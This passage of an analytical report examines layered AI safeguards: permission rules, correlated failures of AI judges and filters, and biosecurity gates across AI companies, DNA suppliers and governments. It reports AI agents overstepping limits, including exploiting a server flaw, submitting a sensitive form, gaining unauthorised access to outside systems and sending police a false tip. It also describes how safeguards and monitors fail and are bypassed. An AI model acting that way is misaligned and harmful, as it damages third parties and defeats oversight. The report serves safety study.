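Meta is also researching whether a second AI system could give approval instead of a person. This would save people time, but the protection would again depend on a model's judgement, which the rule was meant to avoid. The second system might follow a planted instruction too.

### Anthropic's withdrawal of internet access

Anthropic chose a stricter response than the Rule of Two in a case from October 2026. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes occasions when Claude did things it should not have done on real websites, some of which belonged to American government agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form and worked around restrictions on what it could reach. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

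Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). It will keep access suspended until it is confident it can monitor and control its agents, according to the Ukrainian article *Anthropic Cannot Reliably Control Its AI Agents* (Sizov, 2026). Anthropic also said its alignment training was not yet sufficient for skills such as searching and using a computer. It could remove web access immediately, but it did not yet know how to train the behaviour away.

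The Rule of Two would not necessarily have prevented these incidents. Sizov describes agents that went too far while looking for information online, without instructions from an attacker. In one case, an agent sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Doing that requires no private data, only the ability to use the web and submit a form. Meta's web research assistant has the same two abilities and complies with the rule. The incident therefore supports Willison's objection to treating that pair as safe and shows that the pair can cause trouble even without a malicious instruction.

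Removing internet access blocks a single permission. It is effective partly because the categories overlap, since internet access is both a large source of untrusted content and the main route for outside communication. Removing it also prevents Anthropic from testing how its agents behave on the live web, including whether their behaviour has improved. Anthropic can accept this limitation more easily in its own evaluations than in a product whose customers want an agent that can search.

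AISI has made a similar change and no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In 9 of 43 test runs, Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

### Checking permissions and checking knowledge

Permissions are easier to check than a model's knowledge because they are settings outside the model. An engineer can read the list of tools an agent may use and test whether its environment blocks an attempted connection. The result does not depend on how cleverly someone words a prompt, and the engineer does not have to judge how autonomous the whole system is. A test of a model's knowledge can mislead if the model fails on purpose or can work out the missing facts from other facts it knows.

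The check still depends on how accurately engineers understand their own systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 records of tests in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. That search missed another set of connected tests, which contained the fourth case. The company later scanned roughly 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

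Anthropic has since added a classifier, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that watches for a model unexpectedly gaining internet access or trying to escape its test environment. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This protects against a wrong setting, but the classifier can make errors that correctly disconnecting a cable would avoid.

The Rule of Two would be hard to apply to the kind of biological misuse in Righetti's estimate. Coaching and planning are abilities of the model itself, so there is no list of settings to inspect. Starting a fresh session also offers little protection, because it clears the agent's context but the person still remembers the last answer.

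Human approval also works differently. The owner of an inbox has a reason to refuse a suspicious request, because they don't want a stranger reading their email, but someone who wants help with a biological attack would approve every step, so somebody else would have to give approval. The contents of a particular inbox also have few substitutes, whereas scientific knowledge often has many.

The rule applies better to biological work that requires someone to grant access. For example, a laboratory could let one agent read outside material and design experiments, let another operate equipment using only approved instructions, and require a biosafety officer's approval before any agent did both. The laboratory could check these permissions much as a company checks an email assistant's. This would stop an agent from completing the work alone, but it wouldn't stop a person with laboratory skills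 from carrying out the agent's design by hand.

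## Measurements of whether layered safeguards fail together

Permission settings can be wrong, classifiers miss cases, and people approve requests without reading them. Developers therefore often use several safeguards, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail, a strategy known as *defence in depth*. If the safeguards fail independently, their miss rates multiply. Two safeguards that each miss 10% of cases would together miss 1%, and three would miss 0.1%.

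Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report*, write that AI developers are adopting defence in depth, and endorse the approach. They describe four layers: training, safeguards in the finished product, monitoring after release, and society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where a hazard gets through only if the holes line up. They consider every current technique flawed but think layering can give much stronger protection. They also report that skilled attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time with ten attempts.

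The benefit of layering depends heavily on how often the safeguards fail together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the safeguards all fail in the same conditions, the joint failure rate is still 10%, and nine of them add nothing. Nobody could run enough tests to confirm the lower figure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, similarly argue that experiments cannot establish that software failures are independent at such low failure rates.

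### Why safeguards fail together

If two safeguards have miss rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both miss the same case is

P(both miss) = p₁ × p₂ + covariance

When two safeguards miss the same cases more often than chance would predict, the covariance is positive and their failures are *correlated*.

Hard cases alone can make two filters fail together more often than multiplying their miss rates predicts. Suppose two filters each catch all of the 90% of harmful requests that are easy to recognise, and each miss half of the remaining 10%. Each filter's overall miss rate is 5%, so multiplication predicts that both will miss 0.25% of harmful requests. Even if their mistakes on the hard requests are independent, the true rate is 10% × ½ × ½, or 2.5%, which is ten times higher.

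Ghanem (2026) argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that AI systems often share training data, an underlying model, software tools or similar safety training, in addition to hard cases. Buying a second system from another company removes only some of this overlap, because companies train their models on much of the same public text.

### An old experiment with independent programmers

Software engineers once hoped to make critical programs reliable by having separate people write several versions and letting the versions vote on each answer. Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, and ran every program on the same million test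 cases.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two of those cases, eight programs failed at once. Students who had never met made the same mistakes, such as forgetting one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line.

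Supporters of the voting method objected that better programming practice would have removed these faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that a later NASA-led study had also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently, and that its programs were developed much as the critics preferred. They had never claimed that voting was useless. On average, one of their programs failed about once in 1,400 cases, while a vote among three failed about once in 25,000.

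*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 AI-written programs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million cases, compared with 115 predicted. Voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but the average would have been below one if failures had been independent. Of all possible trios, 68% never failed. Many of the joint failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the instructions, which every AI had received.

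### Alignment methods with the same weaknesses

Dung and Mai ask whether the same problem affects alignment methods, which are ways of training or designing an AI system so that it does not cause harm. They took seven methods and seven conditions that might defeat them, and reasoned through each pairing. The table gives their verdicts on four of the methods:

- *Human feedback*: people rate a model's answers, and training reinforces the ones they prefer.
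- *Debate*: two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.
- *Representation engineering*: researchers find the internal activity linked to a concept such as honesty, and change it.
- *Scientist AI*: the system without goals that Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed.

| Condition | Human feedback | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
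| Developers will not accept the cost of safety | Resistant | Unclear | Resistant | Vulnerable |
| AI becomes extremely capable, or improves suddenly | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Resistant | Unclear |
| Models learn early in training to feign good goals | Vulnerable | Resistant | Vulnerable | Resistant |
| AI systems collude | Resistant | Vulnerable | Resistant | Unclear |
| Training on one narrow bad behaviour spreads to others | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Resistant | Resistant |
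| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Resistant | Resistant |
| Good behaviour in training carries over badly to new situations | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Resistant |

Two more of the seven methods, feedback from an AI and the supervision of a strong model by a weaker one, have all the weaknesses of human feedback and are also vulnerable to collusion. All three methods are cheap and fit easily into how companies already train models. But even if a company used all three, any one of five conditions could make all three fail.

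Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, since only the last condition in the table could make both fail. Dung and Mai therefore want more research on combining them, although they knew of no leading model trained with debate. Scientist AI's only clear weakness is its cost, but that could stop companies from using it.

The remaining method is iterated amplification, in which a person breaks hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AI systems and uses the results to train a stronger one. The paper's table marks this method as resistant to AI systems faking good goals and to collusion, but the text says it may be vulnerable to both.

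Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a method with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one with common weaknesses. For example, if an existing safeguard misses 10% of cases, adding a second that misses 5%, all of which the first also misses, leaves a joint miss rate of 5%. Adding one that misses 20% of cases, independently of the first, leaves a joint miss rate of 2%.

Their comparison is theoretical, and they call it exploratory. It identifies conditions in which a method might fail, but not how often it would. Two methods that are both vulnerable to deception also might not fail on the same deception. To measure how often safeguards fail together, researchers have to run several of them on the same cases.

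### One rule layer and four AI judges

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured whether layers fail together in gates that check each action an AI agent proposes before the agent carries it out. The test set contained 1,119 actions labelled in advance, including 560 that a gate should block. One layer was a set of 174 fixed rules that searched each action's text for dangerous patterns. The other four were AI judges, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, which read the action and gave a verdict.

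| Pair | Miss rates alone | Predicted joint rate | Measured joint rate | Effective layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) | 2.06 |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) | 1.32 |

The rules and the judge missed about as many cases together as multiplication predicts, while the two judges missed almost five times as many. The last column expresses this as the number of independent layers that would give the same joint miss rate:

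n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates, which for two layers is √(p₁ × p₂). For the two pairs in the table:

- Rules and a judge: ln(0.0125) / ln(0.119) = −4.38 / −2.13 ≈ 2.06
- Two judges: ln(0.0518) / ln(0.105) = −2.96 / −2.25 ≈ 1.32

For two layers, n is 2 if they fail independently and 1 if they have equal miss rates and always fail together. If their miss rates differ, the minimum n is slightly higher (1.06 for the rules and the judge).

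The other pairs followed the same pattern. Together, the rules and any one judge were worth 1.80 to 2.13 layers, and any two judges were worth 1.21 to 1.57. Using judges from different companies made little difference. Yang also tested a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek on 431 of the harmful actions. Pairing it with another judge gave 1.31 to 1.43 layers, and pairing it with the rules gave 1.84.

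These figures treat a case as caught if a layer refers it to a person. OpenAI's judge made many referrals, and its miss rate rises from 1.4% to 9.8% if nobody reviews them. The four judges together missed 5 cases with a reliable reviewer and 19 without one, while the rules combined with one Anthropic judge missed 7 either way. A company whose staff approve referrals without reading them is closer to having no reviewer.

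Improving one layer of safeguards does not always improve the whole stack. Yang added rules about cloud computing, which cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% when referrals counted as misses. The new rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. A company that evaluated only the rule layer would have measured an improvement that made no difference to its overall protection.

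### Limits of Yang's measurements

The number of effective layers measures how much the layers' failures overlap, so two bad safeguards can score well. The rule layer missed 52.9% of 87 harmful actions in areas its rules did not target, such as cloud identity and databases, compared with about 6% elsewhere. Two independent layers that each missed 52.9% would count as two full layers but would together let through 28% of harmful actions.

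Yang also did not establish that the rules and the judges fail independently. Their overlap was too small to detect, but there were so few joint misses that the 95% interval for the pair in the table is wide, from 1.72 to 2.48 layers. All of Yang's planned formal tests of independence failed. The rules and all three sets of cases came from Yang's own project, which had used some of the cases to improve the rules. On a set from another team, every layer missed most of the harmful actions, and the rules and judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

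No attacker adapted to the safeguards during these tests. Someone who deliberately looks for actions that both layers miss could find them far more often than 1.3% of the time, so the result applies better to an agent's ordinary mistakes than to determined misuse.

### Panels of AI judges

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) suggests that adding more AI judges has limited value. Kohli asked nine models from seven families questions such as whether one sentence followed from another, and counted an answer as correct if most of 100 people had chosen it. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The panel's majority vote was no better than the best single model.

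Kohli estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth with a standard formula from survey statistics, which differs from Yang's measure:

effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and r = 0.39, the panel is equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Adding more equally correlated judges could not raise this number above 1/r, or about 2.6. Some of the shared errors may be reasonable answers, since Kohli deliberately included questions on which people disagreed.

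*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels in online shops, found that 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so mixing families helped somewhat. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten judges were worth 3.5 independent votes, and that changing the model family, the prompt or the random starting point of training did not eliminate the shared errors.

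The problem may grow as models improve. Ghanem cites research by Goel and colleagues in which more capable models made more similar mistakes. A company that replaced all its judges with more capable ones might therefore lower each judge's miss rate but make their remaining mistakes overlap more.

### Safeguards under attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured whether safeguards fail on the same requests when attackers know which safeguard they face. They put seven safeguards around an older open model, Vicuna-7B, and tested them with 100 kinds of harmful request. Some requests were easier to get answered than others, so even two separate attacks on the unprotected model tended to succeed on the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards had a correlation clearly different from that. The safeguards did not fail independently,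 but Alotaibi and Ahmed could not tell how much of the overlap came from shared weaknesses rather than the requests themselves.

Almost all of the protection from the seven safeguards came from one, a separate model that classifies requests and answers. It cut the attackers' success rate from 74% to 3%. Another safeguard cut it only to 65%, and the other five had no clear effect. A second type of attack succeeded against the classifier 19% of the time. The measurements date from 2026 and used a model released in 2023, so they may not apply to today's systems.

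Alotaibi and Ahmed also tried to predict the performance of the whole stack from tests of single layers. Wherever the data were good enough to compare, the predictions underestimated both how many attacks would succeed and how many harmless test requests the stack would refuse. The predicted refusal rate was 60%, but the actual rate was 83%. Refusals build up because any layer can block a request. A developer that adds layers with overlapping weaknesses may therefore lose a good deal of legitimate use for very little extra safety.

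### Two gates on two capabilities

Suppose a harm requires two capabilities and a provider has a detector for each. The provider could put a separate gate on each capability, so that blocking either one prevents the harm, or build one combination gate that acts only when both detectors respond. The separate gates fail only if both detectors miss, while the combination gate fails if either does.

The next table applies the miss rates of Yang's two judges to these designs. It is only an illustration, because those judges examined the same action and did not look for different capabilities.

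| Errors of the two detectors | Misuse missed by separate gates | Misuse missed by a combination gate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.1% | 20.0% |
| Overlapping as much as those of Yang's judges | 5.2% | 15.9% |
| Identical | 10.5% | 10.5% |

If the errors are independent, separate gates are much safer than a combination gate. This advantage shrinks as the errors overlap, and it disappears if one weakness defeats both detectors. In that case, the second gate adds no protection but still obstructs people who need only the capability it controls. The combination gate would stop just as much misuse without obstructing them. So the more a provider can make its detectors differ, the more reason it has to prefer separate gates.

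Using a separate filter for each capability has another disadvantage when people can try repeatedly. Suppose two independent filters each miss 10% of attempts. If both check every request, someone who makes 20 attempts has an 18% chance of getting at least one past both. If each filter guards a different capability, the same person can make ten attempts at each and has a 42% chance of obtaining both. A provider can reduce this risk by suspending accounts after several blocked requests, counting blocks from both filters.

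Providers gain most by pairing different kinds of safeguards. For example, a company could use a permission setting to control one of an agent's capabilities and an AI judge to watch the other. A prompt that fools the judge does not change the setting. Ghanem argues that such fixed checks can supply the independence that AI judges lack, but only for the faults they cover. A fixed check cannot help if the people who wrote it did not foresee the harm. Removing knowledge from the model can also serve as a layer, since a jailbreak does not restore it.

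Different kinds of safeguard can depend on the same person's belief, and fail together if that belief is wrong. During tests, Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The testers wrongly believed it was offline, so no technical barrier stood in its way. They had also told it that it was in a simulation, which may have removed its reason to hold back.

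## Biosecurity gates spread across companies, suppliers and governments

One company's safeguards can all fail because one employee misunderstands how they work. Separate organisations are less likely to share the mistake, and in biology they already divide the checking. An AI company sees what someone asks, a DNA supplier sees what they order, and an employer, a funder or an intelligence agency may know why they want it. Each can run its own gate, but usually nobody can see the information, materials and intent together, as a gate on the combination would require. The information itself may be scattered, because people can assemble harmful help from individually harmless answers or from several companies' models.

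### RAND's nine measures

RAND's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* (August 2026) proposes nine measures for governments, companies and scientists. It considers only attacks about ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic or worse, and focuses on preventing a release, according to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026). The measures fall into four classes, and different organisations can act on each.

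| Class | What it checks or changes | Who could act |
|---|---|---|
| Manage access to information | What a person can learn | AI companies; owners of datasets and biological software |
| Disrupt access to materials | What a person can obtain | Suppliers of DNA and equipment |
| Detect signs of misuse | What a person seems to be doing | Companies, suppliers and government agencies |
| Deter attacks | Whether an attack seems worth attempting | Governments and public health services |

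Steph Guerra, the report's lead author, explained the first class in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Drug companies already keep much of their data private, so she worries more about open data and software, including from universities. She supports continuing to produce data for medicine but wants only legitimate scientists to have access to the datasets most prone to misuse. Axios adds that restricting public data could slow scientific progress.

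The last class includes preparing for outbreaks, because an attacker has less to gain if doctors can contain a disease quickly. Deterrence also requires attackers to expect to be identified. CGSR (2026), a workshop summary from the Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, treats detection and attribution as central because most people expect any attack to be covert. It describes the necessary technologies as largely available but not yet joined into a layered system.

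RAND's strategy needs both blocking and deterrence because it considers six kinds of attacker, from an individual or small group with few resources to a state whose AI and life sciences nearly match those of the United States. A lone attacker may fail without information and materials. Ideologically driven groups are fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter. States are hard to block because they have their own experts and laboratories, but they have more to lose.

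An average across attackers can mislead. Suppose a group and a state pose equal risks. Blocking removes 80% of the group's risk but 10% of the state's, while deterrence removes 10% of the group's risk and 80% of the state's.

| Measures | Risk from the group | Risk from the state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Blocking | 0.20 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| Deterrence | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.10 |
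| Both | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

Either approach alone removes 45% of the total risk, and the two together remove 82%. A government that had already invested heavily in blocking would gain little from improving it further, because most of the remaining risk would come from the state.

Deterrence and checks on intent also don't prevent accidents. Georgetown University's CSET examines both a laboratory accident during legitimate research and a deliberate attack, and looks for points where policy could intervene in each. A well-meaning scientist would pass a check on intent, so preventing accidents depends more on what work laboratories allow and how safely they do it.

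### Checking orders for DNA

Laboratories can order DNA with a sequence they specify. Before making it, a supplier can compare the order with a list of sequences from dangerous organisms and investigate any match. This gate works whichever AI model the customer used, and even if they used none.

A list covers only the threats its compilers know about. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* argues that fixed lists will not be enough once people can easily design new organisms. It described that ability as considerably beyond the most advanced AI systems of the time, though perhaps closer than it seemed. In September 2026, Guerra wrote in *Newly created viruses are a warning* that scientists had recently shown that AI could help produce novel viruses. ScholarPeer reports that researchers found that screening tools did not reliably catch some AI-designed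 sequences, and that they then patched the gap.

Suppliers could check a customer's software logs as well as the DNA sequence. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) includes screening "metadata/audit logs before DNA synthesis" among its priorities. An audit log records what someone did with a piece of software, so a supplier could use it to check how the customer arrived at a design. This would connect a gate on information to a gate on materials without requiring the AI company and the supplier to share all their records. However, the design software would have to keep trustworthy logs, which is hard to guarantee when people can download and alter it.

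### Forecasts of two safeguards together

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 superforecasters, about the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The experts' median forecasts were:

- 0.3% as a baseline
- 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems
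- 0.4% if AI reached that level but developers safeguarded their models and governments made DNA screening mandatory

On a simple reading, AI adds 1.2 percentage points of risk and the two safeguards together remove 1.1 of them, or 92%. The 0.4% forecast is for both safeguards combined, so it does not show how much each contributes. If they were equally effective and failed independently, each would have to stop about 71% of the added risk, but the total would be the same if one stopped 92% and the other stopped nothing.

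The 92% figure assumes that the safeguards leave the 0.3% baseline unchanged, but DNA screening can also stop people who do not use AI, so it may lower that baseline. If it halved the baseline to 0.15%, the remaining 0.25% would come from AI, and the safeguards would have removed 79% of the risk that AI added. A forecast for each safeguard alone, with and without the AI ability, would separate these effects.

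The 0.4% figure is an expert judgement that assumes two safeguards work as described, not a measurement of any existing filter or supplier. Most of the experts were also wrong about when AI would reach the specified level. They expected it after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 matched the top virologists on the test in 2025.

The forecast still supports using different kinds of gate at different organisations. An AI filter checks the conversation, so wording that gets past it has no effect on a supplier's check of the sequence. But failures of the two checks could be correlated, because better biological design software might increase what AI can contribute and also make lists of known threats less useful.

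### What one AI company could see

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. Anthropic believes no private company had published such evidence before. It withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries involved, and does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm.

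| Subject | What Anthropic saw | What remained uncertain | Effect of the biology filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mosquito-borne virus | A funding application for risky research at a military institute | Whether the aim was medical or military | Blocked the requests |
| Avian influenza | Several weeks of planning and thousands of messages | Whether the work would help people detect a dangerous strain or create one | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
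| Poxviruses | A whole funding application that Claude drafted in about an hour | Whether someone would use the findings to weaken a virus or strengthen one | Did not block it |
| Animal venoms | A state-supported programme to design painkillers and other drugs | Whether anyone would use the same methods to design harmful compounds | Largely did not interfere |
| Toxins | Progress reports that deliberately kept the substances vague | Why the researcher wanted them vague | Largely did not interfere |

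In the first case, Anthropic was more concerned about the combination of subject and institution than it would have been about either alone. Investigators then found that the request came through a platform serving dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists. The platform's developer had arranged for another company's model to answer sensitive requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts and told the other AI companies and government authorities, but the operator regained access within days. The research continued, and Claude helped edit the results.

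Anthropic could learn about a project's subject, the institution behind it and attempts to hide either. But hiding is weaker evidence of harmful intent than it seems, because the scientists were in places where Anthropic does not offer its service and would have had to conceal their location to use Claude for anything. Anthropic could establish the location of the users in the venom and toxin cases much more easily than their intent, and it banned them for breaking its regional rule.

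Users may not know the purpose of their work. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research. Even a perfect check of such a researcher's intent would find nothing harmful, so a gate on intent has to consider the institution as well as the individual.

The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* describes the cases as "several potential plots", a stronger claim than Anthropic made. The newspaper reports that Anthropic could not determine whether the research was legitimate and erred on the side of caution. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, called the situation "incredibly nuanced".

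Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Blocking every biologist at those institutions would therefore mostly stop harmless work. Anthropic has published too few details for outsiders to check how it classified these efforts, and its investigators could examine only activity on its own models.

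Anthropic says the filter did not fail in the last two cases. It is meant to stop novices from making known biological weapons, and these users were experts working on new compounds. The company concludes that a filter alone cannot allow the beneficial uses of such work while preventing the harmful ones, because people pursuing either may ask the same questions.

### Access for vetted researchers

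A trusted access programme tries to solve this by checking the user as well as the question. A researcher provides proof of identity, an institution and a purpose, and the company unlocks abilities that it withholds from everyone else. This is a gate on the combination of ability and user. Anyone can ask about ordinary biology, but only approved scientists can get help with sensitive work.

The purpose matters because approval for one project need not cover another. A company might let a vaccine researcher model one family of viruses, then review the account if the researcher started asking about unrelated toxins. The company would need to keep some record of the conversations to do this. Anthropic argues that providing safe access to advanced biological abilities requires knowing about accounts and institutions and retaining enough data to identify misuse. According to Axios, Anthropic's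 most capable model did not offer protein design for general use in August 2026.

Vetting can also fail. Most of the scientists in Anthropic's cases probably had genuine qualifications, so a check of degrees and employers might have approved them. An approved person could also share an account. In the poxvirus case, one account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A programme that checks users only when they join would miss such sharing, but monitoring them continuously would intrude more on their privacy.

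Some legitimate researchers may lack access because they never apply. Suppose that 70% of the researchers with a legitimate need for a restricted capability apply for it, and the company approves 95% of them. About a third of those who need the capability would still lack access, although the programme would record only one wrongful rejection for every 20 applicants. Students, independent researchers and scientists in poorer countries may find it especially hard to supply the expected documents.

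Little public evidence exists about wrongly blocked researchers. Anthropic says that it restricts a wide range of biology questions on recent models, especially Claude Fable 5, but its account of the five cases does not include the number of harmless requests the filters refused. The developer in the first case described routing requests to other models as a remedy for excessive refusals. This is evidence that refusals annoyed academic customers, but some of the refused requests concerned research that Anthropic had good reason to block.

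Companies could collect better evidence by having independent biologists review a random sample of blocked requests. The sample would need to include requests from people who gave up after one refusal, because a count of appeals would leave them out. Companies could then survey researchers to find out whether the refusals delayed them by a few minutes or ended a project.

### Pausing a release

A developer that does not trust its filters can delay the model's release. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay on slowing AI development and steps the company had taken. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The company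 had found the classifiers "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) explains that the delay of at least six weeks applies to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for Anthropic's next model. The release pause depends on the quality of the filters and has no stated end date. Johnson seems to merge these two decisions by describing the release as delayed by six weeks. Anthropic also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring and controls.

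A more capable model needs a better filter even if people misuse it no more often. Suppose a filter misses 5% of harmful requests and a new model's answers are four times as useful to an attacker. To keep the expected harm the same, the developer would have to reduce the miss rate to 1.25%. With the old filter, the expected harm would quadruple, even though tests would still show a 5% miss rate.

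The pause blocks everyone who would have used the new models, including people with no interest in biology, so it is far less targeted than vetted access. It is also easy to reverse, unlike training a model without the relevant knowledge. Because the pause covers only general release, Anthropic could still offer a model to a small group of approved users. The quoted statement refers to misuse in general, so the pause may not be a response to biological risks.

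One company's pause has little effect on someone who can use a competitor's model. Amodei hopes Anthropic's example will put pressure on other developers, and he proposes legislation to cover them all. He is open to limits on the computing power used for AI research, but prefers a rule barring developers from training or deploying new models until they have suitable safeguards. He thinks this would give them a reason to build safer technology.

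### Pooling warning signs

RAND proposes that AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies pool their warning signs, because signs that each would dismiss alone may form a pattern when combined. For example, an AI company might notice unusual questions about a virus, while a supplier notices an order that does not fit the customer's stated research. Neither observation alone would justify calling the police, but if both concern the same person, someone should probably ask that person what they are doing.

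Suppose each sign multiplies the odds of harmful intent by ten, and the signs are independent. If one person in 100,000 has such intent, a single sign raises the odds to about one in 10,000, and both signs raise them to about one in 1,000. Those odds justify a discreet check but not an accusation. Professional virologists may produce both signs in their normal work, so the true odds could be much lower.

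Pooling information also reduces privacy. It helps most with signs too weak for one organisation to act on, and most weak signs concern innocent people. If a company and a supplier have the same million customers and each has weak suspicions about 1% of them, each list contains 10,000 names. About 100 people would appear on both lists by chance. Exchanging the full lists to find those 100 would reveal almost 20,000 names.

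The organisations could reduce this exposure by using cryptography to compare the lists and reveal only the names that appear on both. They could also delete the other records quickly and require an independent official to approve any further investigation. Sharing only strong suspicions would protect more people, but it would discard most of the patterns that pooling is meant to find. Anthropic withheld the scientists' identities in its report partly because naming them could expose them or their laboratories to harm. A leaked list of suspected bioterrorists could expose many more people to harm.

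Pooling records also depends on knowing which ones belong to the same person. In the poxvirus case, an investigator who assumed one person was using the account would have combined the interests of more than a dozen strangers. Someone who uses a false name with the AI company and a real one with the supplier would not be matched. Some business customers also have agreements under which an AI company keeps no record of their conversations. The platform in the first case used such a service. These agreements protect trade secrets and patients' data, so abolishing them would harm many legitimate users.

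Weak signs are difficult to recognise. In another case in Anthropic's report, a Russian buyer used Claude to obtain goods for government and defence customers. Anthropic found this kind of activity particularly hard to identify because each request, such as one for a list of suppliers, seemed ordinary.

### Gaps in coverage

Participation in such a system would be incomplete, which weakens pooled detection more than separate gates. Suppose that 60% of relevant AI use and, independently, 60% of DNA orders go through participating organisations. Only 36% of people would deal with both a participating AI company and a participating supplier. But 84% would deal with at least one, and a separate gate there could stop them if it recognised the danger. Governments should therefore not let suppliers drop their own screening when they join a pooling scheme.

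Attackers can also avoid the organisations that they know participate, so the last few suppliers to join may matter more than the first few.

General AI systems can also weaken gates on specialist software. Some developers of biological tools limit access to trusted users or leave hazardous data out of training. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that general models may increasingly approximate what the restricted tools do, or help users restore abilities that the developers removed. A tool's owner could vet every customer and still lose control of the ability if another company's model became a substitute.

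Abilities can also spread from one company to another without their safeguards. Anthropic reports that since February 2026 it has disrupted further attempts by Chinese AI laboratories, seven in all, to train their own models on Claude's answers without permission. Anthropic also found in its own research that a model trained this way could gain dangerous abilities, including biological ones, even when the answers contained little biology. Claude's safeguards did not transfer to the new model.

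ScholarPeer reports that several of RAND's measures would be weaker if the United States acted alone. An American law can require American suppliers to screen orders, but a customer may be able to buy abroad. Acting alone would weaken deterrence less, because a government can threaten to respond to an attack no matter where the attacker got the materials, provided it can identify who was responsible.

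Existing international rules offer only limited help. The Biological Weapons Convention and similar norms predate current AI and do not suit its particular challenges, according to RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*, which describes a 2025 workshop of about 25 experts in Paris. The convention prohibits biological weapons, but it does not specify when an AI company in one country should warn a DNA supplier in another. Governments would have to agree on what the company and the supplier may share, who may see it and how a wrongly suspected scientist can clear their name. RAND expects its hardest measures to take more than four years to build.
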